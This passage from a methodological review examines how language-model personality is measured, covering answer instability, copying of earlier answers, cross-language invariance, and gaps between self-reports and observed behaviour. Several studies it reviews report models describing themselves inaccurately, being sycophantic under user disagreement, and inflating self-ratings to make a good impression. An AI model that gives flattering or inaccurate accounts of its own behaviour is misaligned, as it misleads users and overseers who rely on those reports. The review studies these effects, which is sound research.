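- Wording: in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, 100 paraphrases produced more variation than reordering did. In the 19 smaller models, the difference wasn't significant.
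- Reasoning: answers varied more when models reasoned in writing first. This test used a temperature of 0.6.
- Conversation history: keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made the four larger models steadier and the smaller ones much more variable.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. They warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could correspond to dangerous lapses in use. But a model that answers "4" nine times out of ten and "5" once has a standard deviation of 0.3, so three standard deviations is less than one point on the scale. Some statements may have produced much larger swings, which would be more worrying.

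A rival explanation is that questionnaires measure language models poorly. A statement like "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" may have no settled answer for a model, and the prompt told models to guess if unsure and not to overthink. If the answer is a guess, it isn't surprising that it changes with the order, or that written reasoning leads to different answers across runs.

Tosato and colleagues tested part of this explanation by rewriting the statements to suit language models. For instance, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before. This is decent evidence that references to human life don't cause the instability, but the new version kept the self-ratings, the five-point scale and the instruction to guess. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that neither version has been formally validated for language models.

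Steadier answers wouldn't have shown that the models had stable traits, either. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item, even when two items described opposite traits. By PERSIST's measure, those models would count as perfectly stable. Tosato and colleagues themselves raise a milder form of this problem, noting that larger models gave more extreme answers, which may have left them less room to vary.

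Better evidence against the strong conclusion comes from a study that didn't use personality questionnaires. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how moral a word is or how strongly people associate it with one gender. Each model rated each word five times per scale. The analysis split every rating into four parts plus an overall average:

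rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is the part of the ratings that the models share, and the model term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word term is a model's distinctive rating of a particular word, as when one model repeatedly rates "nurse" as more feminine than the other models' ratings would predict. This term accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for ratings of its association with gender.

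A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from those of other models. So at least some differences between models are reproducible and go beyond a habit of choosing high numbers. But Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or predict what a model does, and distinctive opinions about words are far from enough to establish a stable character.

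PERSIST doesn't isolate architecture as a cause, because its models also differ in size and training. Larger models vary less, which suggests that the instability is at least partly a matter of degree. PERSIST does show that a questionnaire score from one question order and one wording can't be trusted. To tell whether the variation is measurement error or real inconsistency, researchers would have to check whether the models with the least stable answers also behave the least consistently in real tasks, which PERSIST couldn't do because it measured only self-reports.

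### Consistency from earlier answers

In PERSIST, conversation history steadied the larger models. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire with and without their earlier answers in the context. The study varied one thing at a time, such as the temperature or the order of the answer options, and compared three runs. The table shows some of the largest changes in the share of items that got the same score in all three runs.

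| Model | What varied | Without earlier answers | With earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of the options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Wording of the items | 28.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

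Agreement rose in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and condition. This could mean that context brings out a stable character, or that a model copies the pattern in its earlier answers. Copying will make later answers match across runs if the first few happen to match, but it can make the runs diverge if they differ, which may be why history made the smaller models in PERSIST less consistent.

To test whether the models were copying earlier answers, Sandhan and colleagues changed all of those answers in the context to option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the models normally chose for two or three of the 120 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then chose (c) every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for about 30 to 35 items.

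For Gemini and the small Llama model, this is strong evidence of copying. Sandhan and colleagues infer that the GPT models' answers come partly from an intrinsic personality. That's possible, but those models might just be less likely to continue a suspiciously monotonous pattern. A stronger test would be to plant believable answers from someone with a different personality, such as a shy and careless person, and check whether the model continued in that character.

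The GPT models' average scores also changed the most when earlier answers were added to the context. The models' profiles were consistent within each setting but differed between the two, so high agreement between runs didn't mean their self-reports were stable across contexts.

Another experiment compared consistency with accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. Including earlier answers in the context raised the share of identical scores across runs from 35% to 51%, but the match with the human ratings rose only from 67.9 to 68.7, compared with 67.4 for random answers. The model beat chance more clearly on average error, even without earlier answers (6.9, against 8.2 for random answers), but including them again helped only slightly, lowering the error to 6.5.

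As part of their evidence that their new consistency metrics are valid, Sandhan and colleagues also report that scores differ significantly between the settings with and without context. But a measure of copying would differ between those settings too. In their baseline runs, at a temperature of 0 with nothing else changed, three models gave identical answers every time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so for only 87% of items. OpenAI states that its chat outputs aren't deterministic, so some of this apparent instability may come from how the company runs the model.

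### When the language changes

A change of language raises the question of whether the test still measures the same thing in the same way. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two languages if the same level of a trait leads to the same expected score in both. For a single item, the usual model is

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait

Metric invariance means the loadings are equal, so a given difference in the trait changes the answer by the same amount in both languages. Scalar invariance means the intercepts are equal as well.

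Suppose a caution item has an intercept of 3.8 in English and 3.4 in Chinese, because the Chinese phrase sounds more demanding. The loading is 0.4 in both languages, and the trait is in standard deviations from the average model. The average model then scores 3.8 in English and 3.4 in Chinese, while a model one standard deviation more cautious scores 4.2 and 3.8. Neither model is less cautious in Chinese, and adding 0.4 to the Chinese scores corrects for the difference in wording.

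If the Chinese loading is only 0.1, that correction fails. The average model still drops by 0.4, but the more cautious model drops by 0.7, from 4.2 to 3.5. It will look less stable than the average model, although only the item changed.

Even well-tested questionnaires for people don't always have metric invariance. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, reports that a widely used Big Five inventory had it across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism.

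*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* shows why this matters for models. Switching its nine models from English to Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty, respect for authority and extraversion, and to lower those for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The shift was smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, among others.

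A model's scores may differ between English and Chinese because the translated items work differently or because the model uses the rating scale differently in Chinese. The model may also enact a different persona in each language, which would be a real change in its behaviour. The scores therefore don't establish that GPT-5.4 has the most stable identity of the nine models. Nine models are too few to estimate the loadings and intercepts precisely, but adding a second, independent Chinese translation would be an easier check. If scores differ as much between the two Chinese versions as between Chinese and English, wording alone could explain the difference between languages.

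The same problem arises when researchers score the models' ordinary answers instead of their self-ratings. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) points out that when such scores differ by language, the answers themselves may differ, or the scoring software may work differently in each language. Researchers could test the software by translating a set of answers and scoring both versions. If bilingual readers find the two versions equally cautious but the software scores them differently, the difference comes from the scoring.

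## Whether self-description, behaviour and judges agree

A model that describes itself as cautious, whatever the wording or language of the question, may still act carelessly. Researchers can check for this by having people or an LLM judge rate the model's behaviour. Recent studies have found little convergent validity between self-reports and behaviour, but some of the low correlations are weaker evidence than they look.

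### When a low correlation counts as a failure

Measurement error lowers correlations. If the errors in two scores are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between them. It follows that

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

To correct an observed correlation for unreliability, or attenuation, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the caution and warmth matrix, this raised the correlation from .55 to .75. The square root is also the highest correlation researchers should expect to observe, even if the true scores matched perfectly.

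Suppose self-rated caution correlates .30 with people's ratings of caution across 40 models. If the self-ratings have a reliability of .90 and the people's ratings .40, the highest correlation we could expect to observe is .60. The correlation corrected for unreliability is then .50, so the self-reports may be fairly good and the people's ratings noisy. If both reliabilities are .90, the corrected correlation is only .33, and noise explains little of the disagreement.

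The correction magnifies uncertainty too. The 95% confidence interval around .30 runs from −.01 to .56, and dividing both ends by .60 gives −.02 to .93. The correction also removes only the error that the reliability estimate covers, so if that estimate comes from repeated runs of one questionnaire, the effects of the questionnaire's wording remain. If both measures share a bias, the correction magnifies that as well.

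### A questionnaire written for language models

Many earlier studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, so their low correlations might only mean that human traits describe poorly how models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

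Contreras then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. It produced five factors, covering 100 of the 240 statements:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing enthusiasm.
- Deference: staying within the instructions and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and signalling caution.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
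- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave nearly the same five factors, with similarities of at least .957, where 1 is a perfect match. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor. These figures are excellent, but all the runs used the same 25 models, so the figures don't show that other models would produce the same factors. The five-factor model also fitted the data poorly by conventional standards.

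To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 realistic user requests, four for each factor, and had every model answer each one five times. Three LLM judges rated the 2,500 responses, though no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people gave 906 ratings covering 300 of the responses. The table shows correlations between the models' average scores.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
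|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models did differ in ways that observers could detect. The models' self-reports mostly did not reflect those differences. The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings had a confidence interval of −.07 to .18, which rules out even moderate agreement on average. The use of traits borrowed from humans can't explain this result, because the items were about language models.

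The rating scale might explain some of the disagreement between self-description and behaviour. Contreras compared the 240 statements with the 60 scenarios, which covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour, and found that the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07). Since the two kinds of self-report disagree with each other, at least one of them must also disagree with behaviour. Contreras suggests that rating scales may bring out a "survey-taking" persona different from the one users meet in conversation.

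### Guardedness and verbosity

Self-reports and people's ratings disagree most clearly on guardedness, where their correlation was −.14. People's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, the highest of the five factors, and the self-reports had a reliability of .975 across runs. These reliabilities allow a correlation of up to √(.62 × .975), or .78, so noise can't account for the result. Even the top of the confidence interval, .16, rises only to .21 when corrected for unreliability. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

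The correlation may depend on the requests, though, because a model has little reason to be guarded when someone asks for restaurant recommendations. On the four requests meant to elicit guardedness, the correlation was +.35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. Each model had only about six to nine ratings for those requests, so the result is a reason to repeat the study with more data from such requests, but it is not yet evidence that the self-reports are valid.

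An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for guardedness because of a scoring mistake. It averaged the items without reversing those on which a high score meant low guardedness, and the resulting score correlated −.42 with the correct one. Contreras corrected the mistake and reported its effects. The mistake did not show up in the reliability figures because Contreras had calculated them from correctly reversed items.

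Verbosity is the opposite case. People's ratings of it had a reliability of only .31, so the highest correlation we could expect to observe is about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by that ceiling gives .71. If .71 is close to the true correlation, models describe their own verbosity quite well, and noisy ratings make the agreement look weaker than it is. But the interval around .40 runs from −.18 to .70, which the same division turns into −.32 to 1.25. That range includes zero and impossible values above 1.

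Comparing the models separately on each of the 20 requests gives better support. Self-reported verbosity correlated .22 with people's ratings on average, and the correlation was positive for 13 requests (p = .008). But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It was most clearly related to how often a model offered to do more (.35). The self-reports therefore seem to reflect unrequested extras more than length, which fits the items on the scale.

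Contreras proposes that the contrast arises because training encourages models more strongly to call themselves careful than to call themselves brief. This is plausible but untested.

### Why responsiveness remains unsettled

Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against the LLM judges would have concluded that this scale worked.

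Some of the difference could be noise, since people rated far fewer responses than the judges did. Correcting for unreliability raises .18 to .26. The difference between .53 and .18 is statistically significant (p = .042), but it would not be after correcting for testing five factors.

Contreras's other test isn't sensitive to noise in people's ratings. Assume that one common factor, the models' actual responsiveness, accounts for all the agreement between the three methods. Let a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, say how strongly self-reports, judges and people reflect it. The correlations should then be:

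- Self-report and judges: ab
- People and judges: bc
- Self-report and people: ac

The product of the first two is ab²c, which can't be larger than ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. Noise in people's ratings makes c smaller, but this lowers ab²c and ac in the same proportion.

The observed .18 is below this bound. If the shortfall is real, judges and self-reports share something that people's ratings don't, perhaps a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the overlap, because the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for them.

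But the shortfall might not be real. Contreras estimates the difference between the observed correlation and the bound at −.14, with an interval from −.36 to .07, so a single common factor remains possible. The width of that interval suggests that a study would need roughly 120 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of this size.

### Questionnaires and answers to everyday queries

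*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) avoided raters by measuring how likely a model was to write particular answers. The study used 104 real queries, such as requests for advice about a friend, each with five prepared responses. Earlier research had linked some of these responses to particular traits or values by comparing 681 people's questionnaire scores with their ratings of how similar each response was to their own thinking. A model's agreeableness score, for instance, is the average log-probability of the responses linked to agreeableness, where log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that text.

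Song and colleagues ranked ten values and five personality traits within each of eight open models. Rankings from two questionnaires about the same values had an average correlation of .74, and those from two Big Five questionnaires correlated .77. Correlations between questionnaires and probabilities were lower, averaging .28 to .31 for values and .11 to .26 for personality. These are profile correlations, so they compare the strength of traits within a model, not the level of a trait across models.

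Unreliability could explain some of the gap. If a model has a stable preference for agreeable responses, it should give fairly high probabilities to most of the responses linked to agreeableness. But trait labels explained no more of the variation in the responses' probabilities than random labels did. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaires' consistency doesn't come from stable dispositions. The result could also mean that log-probabilities are a noisy measure of character, because they depend heavily on a text's length and wording.

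Song and colleagues checked the effect of length by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. This changed some correlations but didn't remove the gap. They also analysed people's ratings of the same responses, where the values explained 8.4% of the variance, against 2.3% expected by chance. The responses therefore carry some information about values, but the relationship is weak even in people.

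Some of the order in models' answers to Big Five questionnaires probably comes from models recognising what an item is about. When Song and colleagues showed models an item and asked which trait or value it measured, the models scored between .69 and .83 on average, where 1 is perfect. They scored .09 for the responses to everyday queries. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the rewritten items, the share of variance in item scores that the Big Five explained fell from 49% to 24%. For values it fell from 53% to 43%, a less conclusive change.

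### What a persona prompt changes

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve instruction-tuned models described themselves in questionnaires with how they behaved in tasks from psychology. The questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation. The models also played a card game that measures risk-taking, took a word-association test for social bias, rated their confidence in their answers to factual questions as a measure of honesty, and answered moral dilemmas before and after seeing a user disagree as a measure of sycophancy.

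Many associations between traits and behaviour have a known direction in people. For example, more agreeable people tend to conform more. In AI models, about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The reliability problem also affects this part of the study. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, using 27 runs that combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. If most of the variation between those runs is random, even a good questionnaire would predict behaviour little better than chance.

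Han and colleagues' persona experiment is stronger because it creates large differences on purpose. They told models to be agreeable, then tested how well different scores predicted which answers came from models with the persona prompt. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 50. For sycophancy, the multiplier was 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect, although a differently written persona did raise sycophancy somewhat. Telling models to be self-regulated changed their self-reports but not their risk-taking.

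One could argue that a courteous character can keep its moral views when someone disagrees, so a task that tests whether it gives them up may not measure courtesy. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by testing their tasks on people first. They kept 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports of the matching trait, with correlations from .21 to .54. These correlations may be somewhat too high because the researchers had revised and retested the tasks that failed.

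Yang and colleagues told 14 models to have either a high level of a trait (4 on a scale from 1 to 5) or a low one (2). For 12 of the models, decisions were further from these targets than self-reports were. Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reports were off by 0.31 points on average and its decisions by 0.54.

The decisions did respond to the personas, however. A model that ignored the prompt would get the same score under both instructions, so its average error against the targets of 2 and 4 would be at least 1.0. All 14 models had a lower error than that, although the error for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was only slightly lower, at 0.92. These results may differ from Han and colleagues' partly because an LLM judge scored each decision together with the model's written reasons, and a persona may show more easily in the reasons than in the choice.

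Song and colleagues found a larger gap between questionnaire results and everyday answers when they gave models demographic personas. They told models to answer as, for instance, a person aged 20 to 39, and compared the changes in the models' values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. For that persona, the similarity was .95 for changes on the longer values questionnaire and −.26 for changes in the probabilities of everyday answers. Over all eight personas, the averages were .60 and −.03.

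### A small gap can be misleading

Yang and colleagues also report a single score for how far a model's decisions depart from its self-reports. The score is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the Big Five traits. The people in the study scored 0.445 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.189. The lower score is weak evidence that the model is more consistent than a person because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it gave answers near the middle of the scale in both settings, which left little room for a gap.

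Convergent validity requires that models that report more of a trait also score higher on it in their decisions. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages for the 14 models, ranges from −.42 for neuroticism to .45 for conscientiousness and averages about zero over the five traits. With so few models, none of the five correlations is statistically significant.

### Broad traits and single acts

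These studies may have set too high a standard for personality questionnaires. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, cite research in which correlations between people's broad traits and single acts rarely exceed about .20. People's intentions to perform a particular act predict it much better, with an average correlation of about .47.

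Kocielnik and colleagues therefore wrote items about the specific task. They asked whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They based the items on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape an intention, and the intention leads to the act. Each model answered under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The two versions of the questionnaire described contrasting policies, such as judging independently and deferring to others when unsure.

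The table shows the average correlations within models, across those conditions. The last column shows how well the behaviour itself matched between the two arrangements.

| Behaviour | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | Questionnaire and task in separate conversations | Match between the behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
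| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within a single conversation, the correlations for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking averaged .40, close to the human figure. On the same tasks, the Big Five traits with the highest correlations reached only .06 to .07. Much of the earlier failure may therefore come from asking about broad traits.

This reply is a stronger objection to Han and colleagues' findings than to Contreras's, because broad traits should still predict average behaviour over many occasions. Contreras averaged 100 responses from each model for the judges' ratings and a median of 37 ratings for the human scores, and still found little agreement.

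In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents on tasks such as programming and research. After adjusting for the task and for the software that ran the agent, they found six behavioural traits, including how often a model states a plan. These traits were largely unrelated to the models' Big Five self-reports, with correlations that averaged .11 in absolute value. The reported p-values imply that they compared about 65 models, and with that many, completely unrelated scores would average about .10 by chance.

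The constructs didn't match very well, though. Zhao and colleagues paired extraversion with a trait they call "energetic", which consists largely of phrases like "let me check". A closer pair, conscientiousness and stating plans, correlated at .12. The interval around that correlation runs from about −.13 to .35, which includes the .30 they give as typical of people.

Self-reports and behaviour can disagree even when the questionnaire and the behavioural test closely match in content. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its behavioural scenarios from the questionnaire's statements. Across 25 models, self-reports still often failed to predict which models showed more of a trait in the scenarios.

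### Agreement within one conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues' best results come from conversations in which the model had its questionnaire answers in context while it did the task, so the questionnaire may have caused the behaviour. Suppose a model with no particular tendency to defer to others endorses whatever items it is given and then acts accordingly. It would defer after items about deferring and stand firm after items about independent judgment, so its answers and actions would correlate strongly across conversations even though its underlying tendencies never changed.

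The sycophancy results fit this explanation. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (correlation .59), but their behaviour in one had no consistent relationship to their behaviour in the other, and in Qwen3 235B it almost reversed (−.96). Yang and colleagues use a similar effect deliberately. When they had models state their traits and plan a consistent response before deciding, the average gap between self-reports and decisions fell by 21%.

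Whether self-description and behaviour should be tested in separate conversations depends on the claim. If the claim is that the trained model has a lasting disposition, the two have to agree even when the model has no access to its earlier answers. If the claim concerns an agent whose stored memory will include those answers, it is reasonable to object that separate conversations are an unfair test, since the people behind the human figure of .47 could remember their questionnaire answers when they later acted. For such an agent, agreement within a conversation is evidence of coherence, and a developer could use it by asking for a plan before each task.

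By that standard, honesty is the best candidate, with a correlation of .53 in separate conversations. But when Kocielnik and colleagues combined the four tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed clearly positive agreement. They also call the honesty result provisional. The two honesty policies aren't opposites, so comparing them can't distinguish a real tendency from a general habit of answering in a certain way.

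Implicit bias is the most stable behaviour in the study, but models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. In people, however, self-reported and implicit bias usually have a weak positive correlation. An auditor could use the correlation found in models to predict bias, but anyone who took a model's stated intention at face value would be misled.

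Personas made self-reports more consistent between the two arrangements in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore the lost agreement. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy rose only to .09, and the correlation for honesty fell to .38.

A more direct test would change the model's answers before it starts the task. CAPE did something similar by replacing a model's earlier questionnaire answers with neutral ones. In this test, a model that had said it would judge independently would instead see a record of itself saying it would defer. If it then defers, the text in the conversation is producing the agreement between self-description and behaviour. If it still judges independently, its original answer reflected something that doesn't depend on the model being able to read that answer.

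## What else a character score may be measuring

Scores based on a model's self-description, its behaviour and a judge's ratings could all agree without measuring the intended trait. A model trained to please people might describe itself as warm, write friendly answers and get high warmth ratings from a judge that favours friendly answers. The three scores would converge, but they might reflect eagerness to please rather than warmth. To claim discriminant validity, researchers have to rule out rival explanations like this one.

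*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* lists several alternative explanations for questionnaire scores, including the aims of the model's training, the framing of the prompt, refusals, and uncertainty about whether an item written for people applies to an AI system. Scores from judged conversations may instead reflect answer length or the judge's biases. Most of these explanations predict results that the trait wouldn't, so researchers can test them.

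### Answers that make a good impression

Most personality traits have one end that sounds better than the other. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality* reports on a 2026 study that compared the self-descriptions of seven language models with those of 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Training may have made the models behave that way, or they may be giving the answers that sound best, as a job applicant might to impress an employer. Psychologists call the second possibility socially desirable responding.

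Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models' answers can move in that direction. Nine models enacted 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and rated 60 statements under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the impressive one, reversed the sign for neuroticism, and calculated

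d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts across personas

On the ordinary rating scale, d was consistently large, but d depends on how uniform the shifts are as well as their size. An average shift of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2, while an average shift of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 gives a d of 1. The experiment shows that models can inflate their scores on request, but it doesn't show that they do so when nobody asks.

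Okada and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to make a good impression by presenting the statements in 30 pairs. Each pair combined two traits, as in the invented example "I keep my promises" and "I enjoy new ideas", and the model rated which statement described it better and by how much. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of every statement from 1 to 9, and paired statements never differed by more than 0.18, so neither choice would make the model look obviously better.

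The paired format greatly reduced the shift and still recovered the personas' intended profiles fairly well, although the balance between the two varied by model. It needs more elaborate scoring because, if researchers just counted choices, every point for one trait would be a point lost for another, and a model couldn't score high on every trait even if high scores were accurate. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates how strongly each statement applies and puts all respondents on a common scale.

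### Agreement with any statement

Meyer and colleagues, who traced most of the differences between models on a Big Five inventory to a bias towards one end of the scale, also show how to separate that bias from the trait for a single model. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average answer to items that describe the trait and R the average answer to items that describe its opposite. Then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

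bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on items that describe a cautious person and 3.4 on items that describe a reckless one. Its trait score is 3.4 and its bias is 0.8. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give it a caution score of 4.2, and one with only the second kind would give it 2.6 (6 − 3.4). The same model would look very cautious on the first questionnaire and slightly reckless on the second.

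This bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, including personality scales, risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The more evenly an instrument balanced regular and reversed items, the less the models' answers correlated with each other. This relationship was almost perfect for models (−.95) and weaker for people (−.41). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which most researchers would consider good. On balanced instruments, the correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha turned negative.

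Behavioural tasks have this problem too. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that tends to pick B regardless of content will look like a risk-taker. Researchers can check for this by making option A the riskier one in half the trials.

Reversed items can't detect socially desirable answers, however. A model that gives such answers will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", just as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues point out that their analysis therefore counts desirability as part of the trait. A questionnaire that has passed their test still needs something like the matched pairs of Okada and colleagues.

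### Following an instruction to enact a persona

A score for how well a model enacts a persona may mainly reflect how well the model follows instructions. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, provide some evidence on this. They gave 12 models 15 personas, which were high, neutral or low on one Big Five trait. The models answered interview questions, wrote essays and wrote social media posts, with 30 runs for each task and persona. GPT-4o then rated every sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait, and the researchers calculated three scores:

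- Accuracy is the share of sentences with a rating in the persona's third of the scale.
- Internal consistency is 1 minus half the standard deviation of the sentence ratings within one response.
- Retest consistency shows how similar the distribution of sentence ratings is from one run to another.

Instruction-tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, at 65% versus 41% for Llama 3 8B and 58% versus 41% for Mistral 7B. Enacting a persona is a way of following an instruction, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but it becomes one when someone takes the score as evidence of a firm character. To separate character from general instruction-following, researchers could also give the models unrelated instructions, such as keeping to a rhyme scheme. If persona accuracy correlates as highly with success at rhyming as with a second measure of persona accuracy, the score has little to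 do with personas in particular.

But a model that simply followed instructions well should manage all kinds of persona. GPT-4o, whose accuracy the table shows, didn't.

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (e.g. agreeable) | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Neutral | 40% | 22% | 19% |
| Low (e.g. disagreeable) | 82% | 60% | 43% |

The high personas are also the most flattering, because the researchers scored emotional stability instead of neuroticism. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have pushed models towards desirable traits. If so, a persona score depends partly on how likeable the assigned persona is, and a test with mostly pleasant personas will overestimate how well a model can enact unpleasant ones.

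The scoring may explain some of the poor results for neutral personas. If the judge gives whole numbers, only one of the five ratings, a 3, counts as neutral, while two count as high and two as low. The method also requires each sentence to be neutral on its own. In one example, GPT-4o played someone "neither extrovert nor introvert" who enjoyed coffee and brainstorming with friends but later wanted to be alone. This text scored 0 for accuracy and .06 for internal consistency, while a blander account of an ordinary day got full marks on both.

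Fleeson views traits as distributions of momentary states. On this view, a person in the middle of the extraversion scale has both sociable and quiet moments. A text that shows both may therefore portray that person more accurately than one with higher scores, but the method would penalise a model for writing it.

### Why a correlation of .40 is ambiguous

Shin and colleagues compared their scores with older ones from InCharacter, a 2024 method for interviewing models that play fictional characters. InCharacter scores each response as a whole. The new accuracy and retest scores correlated .91 and .98 with their older counterparts. The internal consistency score had no counterpart, and it correlated only .40 with the older accuracy score and .37 with the older retest score. Shin and colleagues conclude that internal consistency measures a distinct aspect of how well models stay in character.

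A low correlation could also mean that the new score, internal consistency, is noisy. If it measured exactly the same thing as the older accuracy score, and the older score had no error, a correlation of .40 would imply that internal consistency had a reliability of only .16 (.40 squared). If the true correlation were .80 instead, the reliability would be .25. Reliabilities that low would be surprising with 30 runs for each task and persona, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation, but Shin and colleagues don't report the new score's reliability.

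Calculating internal consistency separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered runs would give an estimate of its reliability. If the two halves correlated .90, the reliability across all 30 runs would be about .95, and correcting for it would raise the correlation between the two scores only from .40 to .41, leaving them clearly distinct. If the halves correlated .15, the reliability would be .26 and the corrected correlation .78, so the two scores might measure much the same thing. The correlation of .98 between the retest scores doesn't establish reliability, because both come from the same responses and share whatever was unusual about them.

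A score can be reliable and distinct and still not measure what it is named for. Internal consistency doesn't depend on which persona the researcher assigned. When GPT-4o wrote posts as someone "neither open nor close-minded", only 3% of its sentences were on target, but its internal consistency was .77 and its retest consistency was .92, where 1 is the maximum. It wrote as an open-minded person in nearly every sentence of every run, so it was consistently out of character. Evidence that the score measures coherence would have to come from another method. For example, researchers could ask readers to mark where a text stops sounding like one person, then check whether texts with low scores have more marks.

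### Length and style

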